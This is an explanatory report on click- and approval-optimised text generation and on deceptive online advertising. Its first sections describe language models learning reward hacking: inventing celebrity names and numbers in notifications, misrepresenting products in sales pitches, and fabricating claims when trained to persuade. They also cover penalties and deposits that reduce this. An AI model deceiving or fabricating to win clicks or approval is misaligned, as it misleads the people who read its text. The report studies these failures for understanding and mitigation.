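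A reward model then picks the one that people are most likely to click. To train it, Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users. Like JD.com's reward model, it compares two candidates at a time, and it estimates the probability *r* that the first has the higher CTR. Training reduces the loss

L = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

where *y* is 1 if the first notification really did have the higher rate and 0 if it did not. If the first one won and the model had given it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the model had given it only 0.2, the loss is 1.61.

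Kuaishou's reward model picked the winner in 73.6% of test pairs, compared with 57% to 59% for the models at JD.com and Meta. The companies used different kinds of pairs, so this doesn't prove that Kuaishou's model is better. Its accuracy ranged from 70.0% on the hardest quarter of pairs to 79.2% on the easiest.

In live tests, PushGen's messages replaced older machine-written ones across 85.2% of the volume sent, and CTR for those notifications rose by 14.1%. CTR across all notifications for public videos, including those written by people, rose by 4.0%. The number of daily users also rose, by 0.067%. That figure matters because people who dislike notifications can turn them off or delete the app, but a test lasting several days is too short to show whether many eventually would.

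The reward model chose a suspenseful message for only 11.8% of videos. It chose a message about the plot for 13.6%, an emotional one for 10.8% and a practical one for 9.0%. It kept the old message for 17.0% and chose general or other styles for the rest.

### Celebrity names and specific numbers

Bie and colleagues also explored using the reward model to train the writer itself, through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. They found that clicks depend heavily on celebrity names and specific numbers. This is often harmless, since fans want to know that a video features their idol. But a writer trained to raise the score can learn to add names and numbers even when they don't fit the video. The team describes this as reward hacking and calls the resulting made-up details and factual errors unacceptable in notifications.

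They publish no error rate and no examples. Their account is still somewhat credible, because the company had a commercial reason to use the stronger training method and held back. The fault is harder to fix than the long-windedness Meta corrected with a length penalty, because an invented name adds only a word or two.

For now, Kuaishou trains its writing model only to imitate good notifications and uses the reward model to rank the drafts. Bie and colleagues have postponed reinforcement learning until they add checks on the content.

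Ranking drafts limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an invented celebrity and the reward model always prefers those drafts. If it picks the best of six, the chance that at least one contains the invention is 1 − 0.98⁶, so about 11% of the messages sent would be false. Reinforcement learning could raise that share much further, because it changes which drafts the model writes.

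The team also filters the writer's training examples. Among other conditions, it drops a notification if at least 1% of viewers marked the video as disliked or at least 40% watched only briefly. Bie and colleagues present the filter only as a way to clean noisy data, but it should also reduce reward hacking, because someone who clicks to see a celebrity and doesn't find one will probably leave quickly. Kuaishou can see when viewers leave because it hosts the video, although its reward model still learns from clicks alone.

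Alibaba used the kind of training that Kuaishou postponed. Chen and colleagues trained its product-title model directly on 500,000 pairs from live click tests. Before that training, the model's titles drew 0.46% fewer clicks than human-written ones, so their later advantage depended on it. *RELATE* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning for advertising text but adds a penalty for factual errors and discourages exaggerated claims.

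### The Stanford simulation

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on an audience's approval makes a model less truthful. They studied sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. For the pitches, they used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronic products for training and another 1,024 for testing. Two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had to write a one-paragraph pitch for each product while staying true to its description.

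During training, each model wrote two pitches per product. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 shoppers with different biographies, who each had to buy one of the two and explain why. El and Zou's example biographies are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

The researchers compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most shoppers chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the shoppers said:

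L_TFB = −log π(m⁺ | a) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here *a* is the product description, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two pitches, *m*⁺ is the winner and *t*ᵢ is the comment of shopper *i*. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term as its loss. Neither method rewards accuracy. Both are fairly mild forms of training, since the model goes through the data once and neither method trains it to avoid the losing pitch.

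GPT-4o then checked the test pitches for misrepresentation, with these results:

| Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's headline result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, in which the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand.

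"Sales" here means contests won against a rival pitch. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's pitches won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, 6.3 percentage points more than an even split. Every shopper had to buy something, so the experiment could not show whether people would buy more.

### How strong the evidence is

Llama's increase could easily be due to chance. The number of flagged pitches out of 1,024 rose by roughly four, from 23 before training to 27 after, and luck in which pitches the models wrote could easily produce a difference of seven. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks the untrained model and the one trained with text feedback had the same rate, 2.54%.

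The checker, GPT-4o, adds more uncertainty. It agreed with human judgements on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, those errors would make up more than 40% of the flags on untrained Llama's pitches.

The results together are stronger evidence than any single comparison. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again for both models under both training methods, and the largest rise was for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. If training made no difference, the untrained model would have the lowest of the three rates one time in three. It would have the lowest rate for both models with both audiences about one time in 81, assuming that the four sets of results are independent.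 A small increase is therefore plausible, though its size is very uncertain.

The shoppers' preferences may not have caused the increase. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches won only 50.1% of contests against the untrained model's. Perhaps further training on its own writing was enough to increase misrepresentation. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches, but they compared the trained models only with untrained ones and with each other.

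The social media results provide clearer evidence, and they resemble what happened at Kuaishou. GPT-4o checked the posts for numbers that did not appear in the source article. Training with text feedback raised Qwen's rate of such posts from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 where the article said at least 78. With the second audience, the rate also reached 4.79%, although the untrained model started higher, at 2.70%. Untrained Qwen had learned from neither audience, so the gap between its two starting rates suggests how much these figures vary by chance.

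Llama's rate of unsupported numbers in social media posts fell instead, from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback. It also fell with the second audience. With that audience, Qwen's rate fell too under rejection fine-tuning, and the rate of invented numbers in election speeches did not change on average. Training on approval can therefore reduce false claims as well as increase them. Llama may have improved because it invented numbers more often to begin with, but the experiment doesn't test this.

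### Whether false claims won the sales

El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the answers of the 38 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw pairs of descriptions for about half of 49 products, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 of 925 times, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

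The researchers calculate that such a result would be very unlikely by chance, but they treat all 925 choices as independent, even though 19 people judged each pair. If all 19 had reacted to each pair in the same way, the evidence would amount to only 49 choices, and 56.2% could easily have arisen by chance. People's reactions surely varied more than that, so the evidence is stronger than 49 independent choices would provide but weaker than the researchers calculate.

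Even if the preference is real, it doesn't show that people were drawn to false claims. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches from the trained model would contain a false claim. In the simulation, too, most of the gain must have come from changes in the writing other than false claims. If every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, Llama's share would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 5.9 it gained with text feedback.

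Some of those changes may still have misled people in ways that GPT-4o did not flag. For example, the original description of a watch case did not mention its material. The sales pitch included "high-quality materials" after rejection fine-tuning and specified silicone after text feedback. The silicone claim is easier to check, but vague praise can also raise expectations without any basis.

### From simulated shoppers to real advertising

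The simulated shoppers never saw the original description or used the product, so they could not discover a false claim, return the goods or warn anyone else. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might make training on their feedback safer.

The shoppers also read two full paragraphs and chose what to buy, whereas someone scrolling past an advertisement may click after a glance. The simulation could therefore understate the problem. Clicking is free, so an exaggerated headline can attract clicks even from people who would never buy the product.

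The Stanford simulation used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. This matters less than it may seem, because companies often use small models to produce huge quantities of text cheaply. Kuaishou uses a version of Qwen3-8B to write its notifications, and Alibaba uses a slightly smaller model to write titles. A more capable model might make fewer accidental errors, or it might find subtler ways to exaggerate.

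The simulation also didn't include consumer protection law. American law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, so a real seller has a reason to check pitches before publishing them. Model suppliers can also set limits, but these don't necessarily cover advertising. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on their tasks, OpenAI's system rejected the election material but accepted the sales pitches.

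### What stronger training does

Later experiments suggest that the effect can be much larger with more intensive training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to play the prosecutor in simulations of historical London trials, using only a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and output the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability over three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

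With a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. The trained model also invented claims in a sales task it had not been trained on, where it had to persuade a buyer to view a house. The larger model that played the juror also identified the fabrications, so the results depend heavily on its judgement.

Some of these inventions were unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, the trained models labelled more of them as true than the untrained ones did. Further training to recognise fabrications made the models almost perfect at that test, but they used improper tactics about as often as before. Written guidance on acceptable tactics helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued.

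A penalty worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of improper tactic that appeared in a trial. Suppose a dishonest argument uses two kinds of improper tactic and raises the juror's probability by 0.8, while an honest argument raises it by 0.4. The dishonest argument now earns 0.2 and the honest one 0.4. When the model had not first learned from examples of honest persuasion, the penalty cut the average number of improper tactics by 55% to 57%, but made the model somewhat less persuasive. The penalty reduced distortion less than it reduced coercion, perhaps because it was the same for one invented fact as for ten.

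*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear effect of this kind. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning in favour of a business's interests raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. That training was half as long as the courtroom training and used a different task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

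### Adding a cost for lying

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the penalties that El and Zou's market lacked. In its simulation, models acted as merchants and wrote their own product listings. Under pressure to beat their rivals, the models invented between 63% and 80% of the features they added, even though they had been told to be honest and had no training on sales. Pressure in the instructions can therefore produce far more false claims than El and Zou's training did.

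The researchers then let customer complaints lower a merchant's rating, which reduced its future sales. To protect honest sellers, they ignored complaints up to the level that satisfied customers might make by mistake. The lower rating alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell sharply only when the software also told the merchant, after its rating fell, to reconsider its recent behaviour. When this reminder stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 in the other two. Reputation can therefore restrain an automated seller only if the seller connects its losses with its claims, and a system that learns only from clicks receives no information about complaints.

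In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a deposit in a simulated market where a seller earned $4 on an honestly described high-quality product and $6 by passing off a cheap one as high quality. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with $8. If the claim proved false, the deposit went to the buyer, minus a $1 fee, so a seller caught lying lost $2 overall. Sales of misdescribed products fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and honest trade grew enough to raise sellers' profits.

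The averages come from only five runs of each market, and the runs varied widely. Deposits also made little difference when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way. Sellers misdescribed an average of 8.0 sales with deposits and 9.8 without. However, Lei and colleagues cite some support from outside simulation. In an earlier experiment with human buyers, AI sellers also cheated less when they had to stake money on their claims.

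## Clickbait and deceptive advertisements: the University of Washington studies

*Bad News* (Zeng, Kohno and Roesner, 2020) collected advertisements from thousands of news sites to find out how many misleading advertisements people see online, which simulations of a model's false claims can't show. The same three University of Washington researchers then surveyed roughly a thousand people about their opinions of a new sample. Both studies examine the content of advertisements, not intrusive formats such as pop-ups.

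### Advertisements on news and misinformation sites

In January 2020 the team's software visited about 6,500 mainstream news sites and 1,055 sites known for spreading misinformation. It opened the home page and, on most sites, one article. It took a screenshot of each advertisement it found, clicked on the advertisement and saved the page it led to.

The researchers collected 55,045 visible advertisements, too many to examine by hand, so they labelled only those from 300 sites: the 100 most popular news sites, the 100 most popular misinformation sites, and 100 other news sites about as popular as the misinformation sites. Many of these advertisements had failed to load or were covered by something else on the page, which left 2,419 that the researchers could judge. They gave each a single label from a list based on a first look at the data and on earlier research, regulation and journalism.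 They considered 1,078 (44.6%) problematic.

| Category | Number | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Content farms | 283 | Links to articles or slideshows packed with further advertisements |
| Supplements | 256 | Unapproved remedies for conditions such as tinnitus |
| Advertorials | 228 | Promotions for products, insurance or mortgages written like news articles |
| Sponsored search | 196 | Product offers that lead only to a page of search results |
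| Sponsored editorials | 50 | Articles on a news site that an advertiser paid for or wrote |
| Investment pitches | 43 | Sensational claims about returns or a coming crash |
| Misleading political polls | 14 | "Polls" that require a name and email address |
| Potentially unwanted software | 8 | Download offers made up mainly of misleading buttons |

"Problematic" is much broader than "deceptive". Content farms and sponsored search make up 44% of the total, and both can waste people's time without giving them false information.

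The biggest difference was between native advertisements, which imitate a site's own links to articles, and display advertisements, which are boxes and banners. The team labelled 87% of native advertisements problematic. For display advertisements, the paper's text gives 20%, but its table lists 225 out of 1,350 (16.7%).

The overall figure of 44.6% is probably too high because display advertisements failed to load more often than native ones (56% of the time, compared with 31%). If the missing advertisements of each kind resembled those that loaded, the problematic share would be about 38%.

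Zeng and colleagues found no clear difference between the advertisements on misinformation sites and news sites, although they had expected those on misinformation sites to be worse. On article pages, 58.7% of advertisements were problematic on the misinformation sites and 52.1% on the most popular news sites. On home pages, the figures were 31.2% and 43.6% respectively. Individual sites differed more. Depending on the sample and type of page, between 32% and 57% of the sites with advertisements carried any problematic ones. Site owners can therefore avoid many problematic advertisements through their choice of advertising supplier and settings.

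### What people disliked

The 2020 labels reflected the researchers' own idea of a bad advertisement. For *What Makes a “Bad” Ad?* (2021), Zeng, Kohno and Roesner first asked 60 people to each describe, in their own words, what they liked and disliked about four advertisements from a set of 30. From the answers, they identified nine reasons for disliking an advertisement and six for liking one.

Participants used "clickbait" for advertisements that grab attention, hide what they are promoting and lead to a disappointing page. One complained: "What is the product? Why do I have to click to find out?" Participants used "pushy" or "manipulative" for advertisements that demand action or try to frighten people. "Deceptive" covered apparent lies and scams, and attempts to blend in with the surrounding page.

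For the second survey, the team collected advertisements from the 3,000 most popular US-registered websites on 30 July 2020, removed duplicates and took a random sample of 500. At least ten of the 1,025 participants judged each advertisement, choosing as many of the 15 reasons as they thought applied. The table gives the share of advertisements for which more than a quarter, half or three-quarters of those who judged them chose the same reason.

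| Label | Over 25% agreed | Over 50% agreed | Over 75% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 37.8% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| Ugly or badly designed | 42.4% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Boring or irrelevant | 48.6% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Deceptive | 28.0% | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Distasteful | 5.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Pushy or manipulative | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Any negative label | 82.8% | 45.2% | 10.2% |
| Any positive label | 76% | 41% | 4.2% |

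Participants were more divided about the ads than the phrase "bad ads" suggests. Majorities agreed on a positive label almost as often as on a negative one, and the median ad scored 3.8 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. The sample leaned towards critics of advertising, since 57% of participants used an ad blocker.

Zeng and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to group advertisements that had received similar mixtures of labels. The worst-rated group contained 31 advertisements and had an average score of 2.21. On average, 68% of judges called these advertisements clickbait and 61% called them deceptive. About a third were for health products such as supplements, and 29% were for software downloads. Another group of 39, averaging 2.8, relied heavily on sexualised or disgusting pictures. A group of 13 glossy advertisements for things like television shows and travel rated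 much higher, averaging 5.23. Across the whole sample, the labels "distasteful", "deceptive" and "clickbait" were associated with larger drops in rating than "boring" was.

The survey measures perceived deception, which may differ greatly from actual deception. People fooled by an advertisement have no reason to call it deceptive and may even rate it highly. The same applies to manipulation, which a majority noticed in only seven of the 500 advertisements. But people sometimes suspected a scam simply because an advertisement looked poorly made.

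### How a fake download button earns clicks

About a quarter of the advertisements in the worst-rated group were what the researchers call decoys, which look like part of the page's own controls. A typical decoy has a large button reading "Download" or "Continue" and gives little information about the product or the company selling it. Such advertisements were rare in the 2020 sample, which included only eight for potentially unwanted software, but they show how deception can raise a click-through rate.

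Someone might open a page to download a printer manual, already intending to click a download button, and see one in an advertisement before finding the real one. They would believe that the button belongs to the site and will fetch the manual, when it leads to a company offering a PDF reader. The word "Download" may be accurate, since the button does lead to a download, but the advertisement misleads them about whose button it is and what they will get.

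An honest advertisement for the PDF reader can attract only people who want a PDF reader. If five visitors in a thousand click it, its CTR is 0.5%. The decoy can attract anyone who wants the manual, and if 30 visitors in a thousand mistake it for the real button, its CTR is 3%. A model trained only on clicks would predict a higher CTR for the decoy because it could not distinguish mistaken clicks from intended ones. In an auction that ranks advertisements by bid times predicted CTR, a bid of $0.10 per click for the decoy would tie with a bid of $0.60 for the honest advertisement.

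The time people spend on the advertiser's page would reveal only some of the mistaken clicks, because not everyone realises the mistake. Some people may install the PDF reader because they think they need it to open the manual. If the advertiser counts installations as conversions, those people look like satisfied customers.

### Whether people click on advertisements they dislike

The Washington studies had no record of real users' clicks. At Yahoo, Zhou, Redi, Haines and Lalmas (2016) could compare clicks with complaints, because users could report an advertisement as offensive. Their measure was

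offensive rate = times users marked the advertisement offensive ÷ impressions

*Uncovering Bias in Ad Feedback Data* (Bron, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, draws on that work to argue that a high CTR doesn't necessarily mean high quality. Many of the advertisements that people marked as offensive could also be seen as provocative, and provocative advertisements attract clicks. This is a good reason not to measure quality by CTR, but it doesn't imply that offensive advertisements usually get more clicks than others.

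The follow-up covered about 40 million users of Yahoo's news app and 200,000 advertisements over two weeks. It counted how often people hid an advertisement by pressing a small "x". The hide rate was 84% lower than the CTR, or about one hide for every six clicks. *Ad Close Mitigation for Improved User Experience in Native Advertisements* (2019), also from Yahoo, found that closing an advertisement was less common than clicking but of the same order of magnitude. These rates are high, given that most people who dislike an advertisement can scroll past it.

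Hides are also an imperfect measure of quality. Bron and colleagues found that young men hid advertisements more often than other users, so an advertisement aimed at young men could look worse than an equally good one aimed at someone else. The advertisements people hid most tended to have spam-like text, words in the image or a lot of bare skin, but advertisements written in simple language also had a higher hide rate. People who clicked on the most advertisements also hid more than average, although the pattern across less active groups was irregular.

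Native advertising provides less direct evidence. In *Bad News*, Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research and the platforms' own claims that native advertisements have a CTR of about 0.2%, compared with 0.05% for display advertisements. Native advertisements, which have far more problematic content, therefore get about four times as many clicks per impression. Some of that advantage comes from the format itself, because people mistake native advertisements, including honest ones, for articles. The figures can't separate this effect from the effect of clickbait.

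However, Bron and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a measure of quality to the ranking increased CTR. In ByteDance's tests of video advertisements, perceived quality and CTR were only weakly related. The evidence supports the modest claim that some widely disliked advertisements do well on clicks, and that dislike alone doesn't stop a click-based system from showing them.

Neither Washington study can show whether click-maximising models caused the bad advertisements. The researchers sampled what appeared on websites, without seeing the bids, the click predictions or the advertisements that lost the auctions. Dishonest sellers could have written the same material for any medium, and weak review or a website's need for money could have let it through. Both samples date from 2020, before platforms widely used language models to write advertisements. A direct test would rank the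 same pool of advertisements with and without predicted clicks, then have people label the ones each method selected.

### Later audits

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) used the Washington team's list of reasons to record what people thought of advertisements in their own Facebook feeds. It also measured how far Facebook's delivery system, as opposed to advertisers' targeting, contributed to unequal exposure to problematic advertisements. Earlier researchers had demonstrated biases in delivery using advertisements they placed themselves, and this study found that those biases also affected real problematic advertisements. This is evidence that the platform's software influences who sees bad advertisements, but it does not show that predicting clicks increases their number.

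*Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large audit, examines advertorials. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers repeatedly visited 450 news sites around the world from three locations and collected about 186,000 distinct advertising links. Their software flagged a link only if the page behind it had the structure of an advertorial and a model trained on security and reputation data classified the page's domain as suspicious. In a test on 731 pages, this method produced no false positives but missed about 40% of the advertorials that human reviewers had identified.

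Even with this cautious method, the researchers found more than 10,000 advertisements leading to problematic advertorials, on 193 of the 450 sites. From any one location, slightly more than a third of the sites, including CNN and The Guardian, showed these advertisements. Visitors from the United States saw about two and a half times as many advertorial domains as visitors from the European Union. Health was the subject of 44.5% of the advertorials but 6% of ordinary advertisements.

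Unlike the fake download button, these advertorials mislead readers into believing that a journalist or an ordinary customer has independently recommended the product. The researchers found one invented author, with the same name and photograph, on at least 11 domains. Seven weight-loss product websites carried a comment from the same username, in identical threads with matching timestamps.

Most of the pages carried a notice somewhere that they were advertisements. Short labels such as "Advertorial" usually appeared at the top, but the median full disclaimer was 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of disclaimers had less contrast with their background than web accessibility guidelines require, and 69% of disclaimers and labels were smaller than the page's median text size. A seller can therefore cite a disclosure that few readers will have seen before they buy.

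This audit can't show whether advertising has become worse since 2020, because it covers other countries and a narrower kind of advertisement. Neither it nor the Washington studies distinguished between advertisements that people wrote and those that software generated, so none of them can show whether AI-made advertisements are more or less deceptive than others.

### Rules against clickbait and misrepresentation

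Advertising platforms say they already prohibit this material. Google's policies ban misrepresentation, and in 2020 the company explicitly added clickbait to that ban. Taboola, one of the largest suppliers of native advertisements, also has content rules. NameCheap and GoDaddy, the registrars of 80% of the advertorial domains, forbid misleading or deceptive content too.

The audits give good reason to doubt that platforms enforce their advertising policies. In 2020 Zeng and colleagues saw many advertisements that broke these policies or met them only technically. They labelled 85.7% of Taboola's advertisements and 16.9% of Google's as problematic. Google still accounted for about a fifth of all the problematic advertisements because it supplied so many. In the 2026 audit, Taboola delivered about 64% of the advertisements that led to problematic advertorials and its competitor Outbrain about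 31%, while Google and Microsoft also delivered some. Papadogiannakis and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 by hand and confirmed every one.

These figures count only the advertisements that got through, so they don't show what share of bad advertisements the platforms block. An advertisement the researchers call "problematic" also doesn't necessarily break a platform's rules. Content farms and sponsored search may annoy readers while complying with every rule, and a platform can reasonably argue against banning everything that a majority dislikes.

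The most disliked groups of advertisements in the 2021 survey included campaign advertisements disguised as opinion polls, such as one asking whether people approved of Donald Trump. The team's later study of advertising around the 2020 election, featured on the University of Washington's *Bad Ads* project page, also covers these polls. Zeng wrote in The Next Web (2022) that some deceptive advertisements may not have violated Google's rules on political content, data collection or misrepresentation, or that reviewers may have missed them.

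Sellers also make review harder. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found advertorials on domains whose home page was blank, returned an error or appeared to belong to an architectural firm, so a reviewer who checked only the home page would miss them.

The structure of the market weakens companies' incentive to check advertisements more closely. An advertisement on a news site usually passes through several companies before reaching the reader, and each can blame another for failing to check it. A company that stops accepting advertisements from a careless supplier loses the sales to a competitor that still accepts them.

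## Intrusive formats and unintended clicks: the Better Ads Standards and China's shake-to-open ads

The Washington studies left out intrusive formats such as pop-ups, which can cause harm regardless of the advertisement's content. Some of these formats make a page harder to read, and others cause unintended clicks.

### The price of an annoying banner

In *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (2013), Goldstein, McAfee and Suri estimated how much annoying ads cost the websites that run them. They took 72 animated banners and made a still version of each from its last frame, which usually had the same design and included the advertiser's name. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated how annoying the banners were on a five-point scale. For each banner, a worker saw either the animated or the still version, chosen at random.

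The 21 most annoying banners were all animated and the 24 least annoying were all still. Removing the animation from a banner often lowered its annoyance rating by more than a point. The still version kept the same product and design, so this is strong evidence that motion itself annoyed people. In their comments, the 141 participants mentioned movement most often, followed by distraction and ugliness. Some said that a shoddy design made them suspect a scam.

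In a second experiment, 1,223 other workers sorted emails into categories such as spam and personal. Each email appeared on its own page, and workers could stop whenever they liked. The researchers randomly varied the pay (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email) and what appeared in the margins: two of the ten most annoying banners, two of the ten least annoying or blank space.

| Margins | Pages viewed, compared with annoying banners | Extra pay needed to offset annoying banners, per thousand pages | Sorting accuracy, compared with annoying banners |
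|---|---|---|---|
| Innocuous banners | 19% more | $1.15 | About 2 percentage points higher |
| Blank | 25% more | $1.53 | About 3 percentage points higher |

The different pay rates made it possible to put a price on the annoyance. An extra 0.2 cents per email led people to view 16.58 more pages on average, and replacing annoying banners with blank space led them to view 12.68 more. The pay rise with the same effect as removing the banners is therefore

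0.2 cents × 12.68 / 16.58 ≈ 0.153 cents per page,

or $1.53 per thousand pages.

Decision Science News' *Those annoying animated ads may cost more than they are worth* compares these amounts with the income from annoying advertisements, which it puts at less than $1 per thousand impressions. This comparison makes the banners look worse than they were. Each page carried two, so the cost compared with innocuous banners was about $0.58 per thousand impressions, not $1.15. A website also loses only the advertising income from the pages its visitors no longer view, rather than having to pay them to stay. If visitors behaved like these workers, annoying banners that paid $1.19 per thousand impressions would bring in as much as innocuous ones that paid $1.00.

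The size of the effect is also uncertain. Workers who saw innocuous banners or none viewed about 21% more pages than those who saw annoying ones, but the standard error implies a range of roughly 3% to 41%. Goldstein and colleagues also warn that their workers could easily switch to another paid task, so the results apply best to websites that people can easily replace, such as news sites. The annoying banners were often ugly or bizarre as well as animated, so the second experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from animation.

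Websites may run such advertisements even when they lose visitors by it. Goldstein and colleagues point out that sales staff earn commission on any advertisement they sell, while the loss of readers is hard to measure. They also describe the change in a website's market share *x* with the equation

x′ = λ(u − u*) x (1 − x)

where *u* is what the site is worth to a user after subtracting the annoyance of its advertisements, *u** is what rival sites offer, and λ is the speed at which users switch. Suppose a site has half the market and is worth one unit less than its rivals. If λ is 0.1, it loses 2.5 percentage points of the market per period. If λ is 0.01, it loses only 0.25. When users leave slowly enough, the most profitable course in this model is to keep the annoying advertisements and let the audience gradually disappear.

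### Motion, flashing and clutter

The lower sorting accuracy suggests that annoying banners interfere with what people are trying to do. In *The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements* (2014), Goldstein, Suri and colleagues studied this more closely by using mouse movements to follow how people read. People remembered what they had read less accurately when annoying advertisements appeared beside it, according to *Abandoning websites* (2014), a press release about the study. In *Do Advertisements Disrupt Reading?*, Lan, Liao and Kruger tracked people's eyes as they read beside advertisements with still images, flashing text or video, and found that the more animated advertisements were more distracting.

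More motion doesn't necessarily help the advertiser. Goldstein and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which animation drew more attention to banners. Moderate animation also improved people's recognition of the advertisement and their opinion of the brand, but fast animation worsened both. In another experiment, people remembered animated banners less often than still ones. A system trained to maximise attention could therefore use more motion than is good for the advertiser.

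Other evidence suggests that intrusive advertisements are sometimes effective. A field experiment that Goldstein and colleagues cite found that people were more inclined to buy after seeing advertisements that were either intrusive, such as pop-ups, or matched to the page's subject, but less inclined to buy after seeing advertisements that were both. Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, also accept that annoying advertisements can work better for some advertisers, and propose charging those advertisers for the effect on users.

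Field evidence on clutter is less specific. Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, report preliminary results from an experiment in which some ad-blocker users removed their blockers. These users had a worse experience online and were less satisfied with recent purchases. This suggests that ordinary online advertising harms people who normally avoid it, but the experiment can't separate the effects of clutter, motion and misleading content, since ad blockers block all three.

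Flashing light or colour can also trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. In 2007 the organisers of the London Olympics removed part of an animated promotional film from their website after reports that it had caused seizures. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, content should not flash more than three times in any second unless the flashes are small or faint enough. The guidelines also require a way to pause, stop or hide movement that starts automatically, lasts more than five seconds and appears beside other content. There is little evidence on how often online advertisements cause seizures.

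There is also little evidence on how moving advertisements affect children and people with attention difficulties. Both groups may well be more distracted by them, since they tend to find irrelevant information harder to ignore. But Goldstein and colleagues tested paid online workers and reported no separate results for people with attention difficulties. Researchers could give both groups the same kind of reading test, with still and animated versions of the same advertisement.

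### How the Better Ads Standards work

The Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group, began in 2016, when the spread of ad blockers was threatening websites' income. It publishes the Better Ads Standards, a list of formats that websites and apps should avoid. According to PPC Land, the Coalition chose the formats by having paid participants read articles on four simulated pages, three with different advertising formats and one with none. Participants rated each page for annoyance, distraction and similar qualities, then ranked the pages. The Coalition combined the answers into a single ranking of dozens of formats.

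A second survey measured how closely annoyance matched people's stated likelihood of installing an ad blocker, and the Coalition used both surveys to set its threshold. The standards therefore reflect the industry's interest as well as the user's. A format that irritates people without driving them to block advertisements could still count as acceptable. The surveys also record what people say they would do after a brief exposure rather than what they do.

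The first round tested 55 desktop and 49 mobile formats with more than 25,000 people in North America and Europe. By September 2026, more than 150,000 people had taken part in the Coalition's research and the list had grown to 23 formats.

| Setting | Formats on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop websites | 6 | Pop-ups, video that plays automatically with sound, advertisements that fill more than half of the main content |
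| Mobile websites | 10 | Flashing animation, advertisements that fill more than 30% of the main content, countdowns that people can't skip |
| Videos of eight minutes or less | 3 | Interruptions partway through, long advertisements that people can't skip |
| Mobile apps | 4 | Full-screen interruptions, video advertisements when an app opens |

Most of these rules require measurement more than judgement. To calculate density, a reviewer adds up the heights of the advertisements in the main part of the page, regardless of what they look like, and divides the total by the height of that part. If the main part is 4,000 pixels high and contains five advertisements of 250 pixels each, the density is 31%, just over the mobile limit. If a longer article made the main part 5,000 pixels high, the same advertisements would take up 25% and comply.

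The standards restrict much less motion than users find annoying. Google's *About mobile ad experiences* says the mobile standard covers animation with rapidly changing background and colours but not animation that doesn't flash. The desktop list has no rule against flashing. One of the most annoying banners in the 2013 experiment showed a woman's arm moving rapidly up and down, and such a banner would be allowed on both phones and computers if it met the other rules.

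### Enforcement through Chrome

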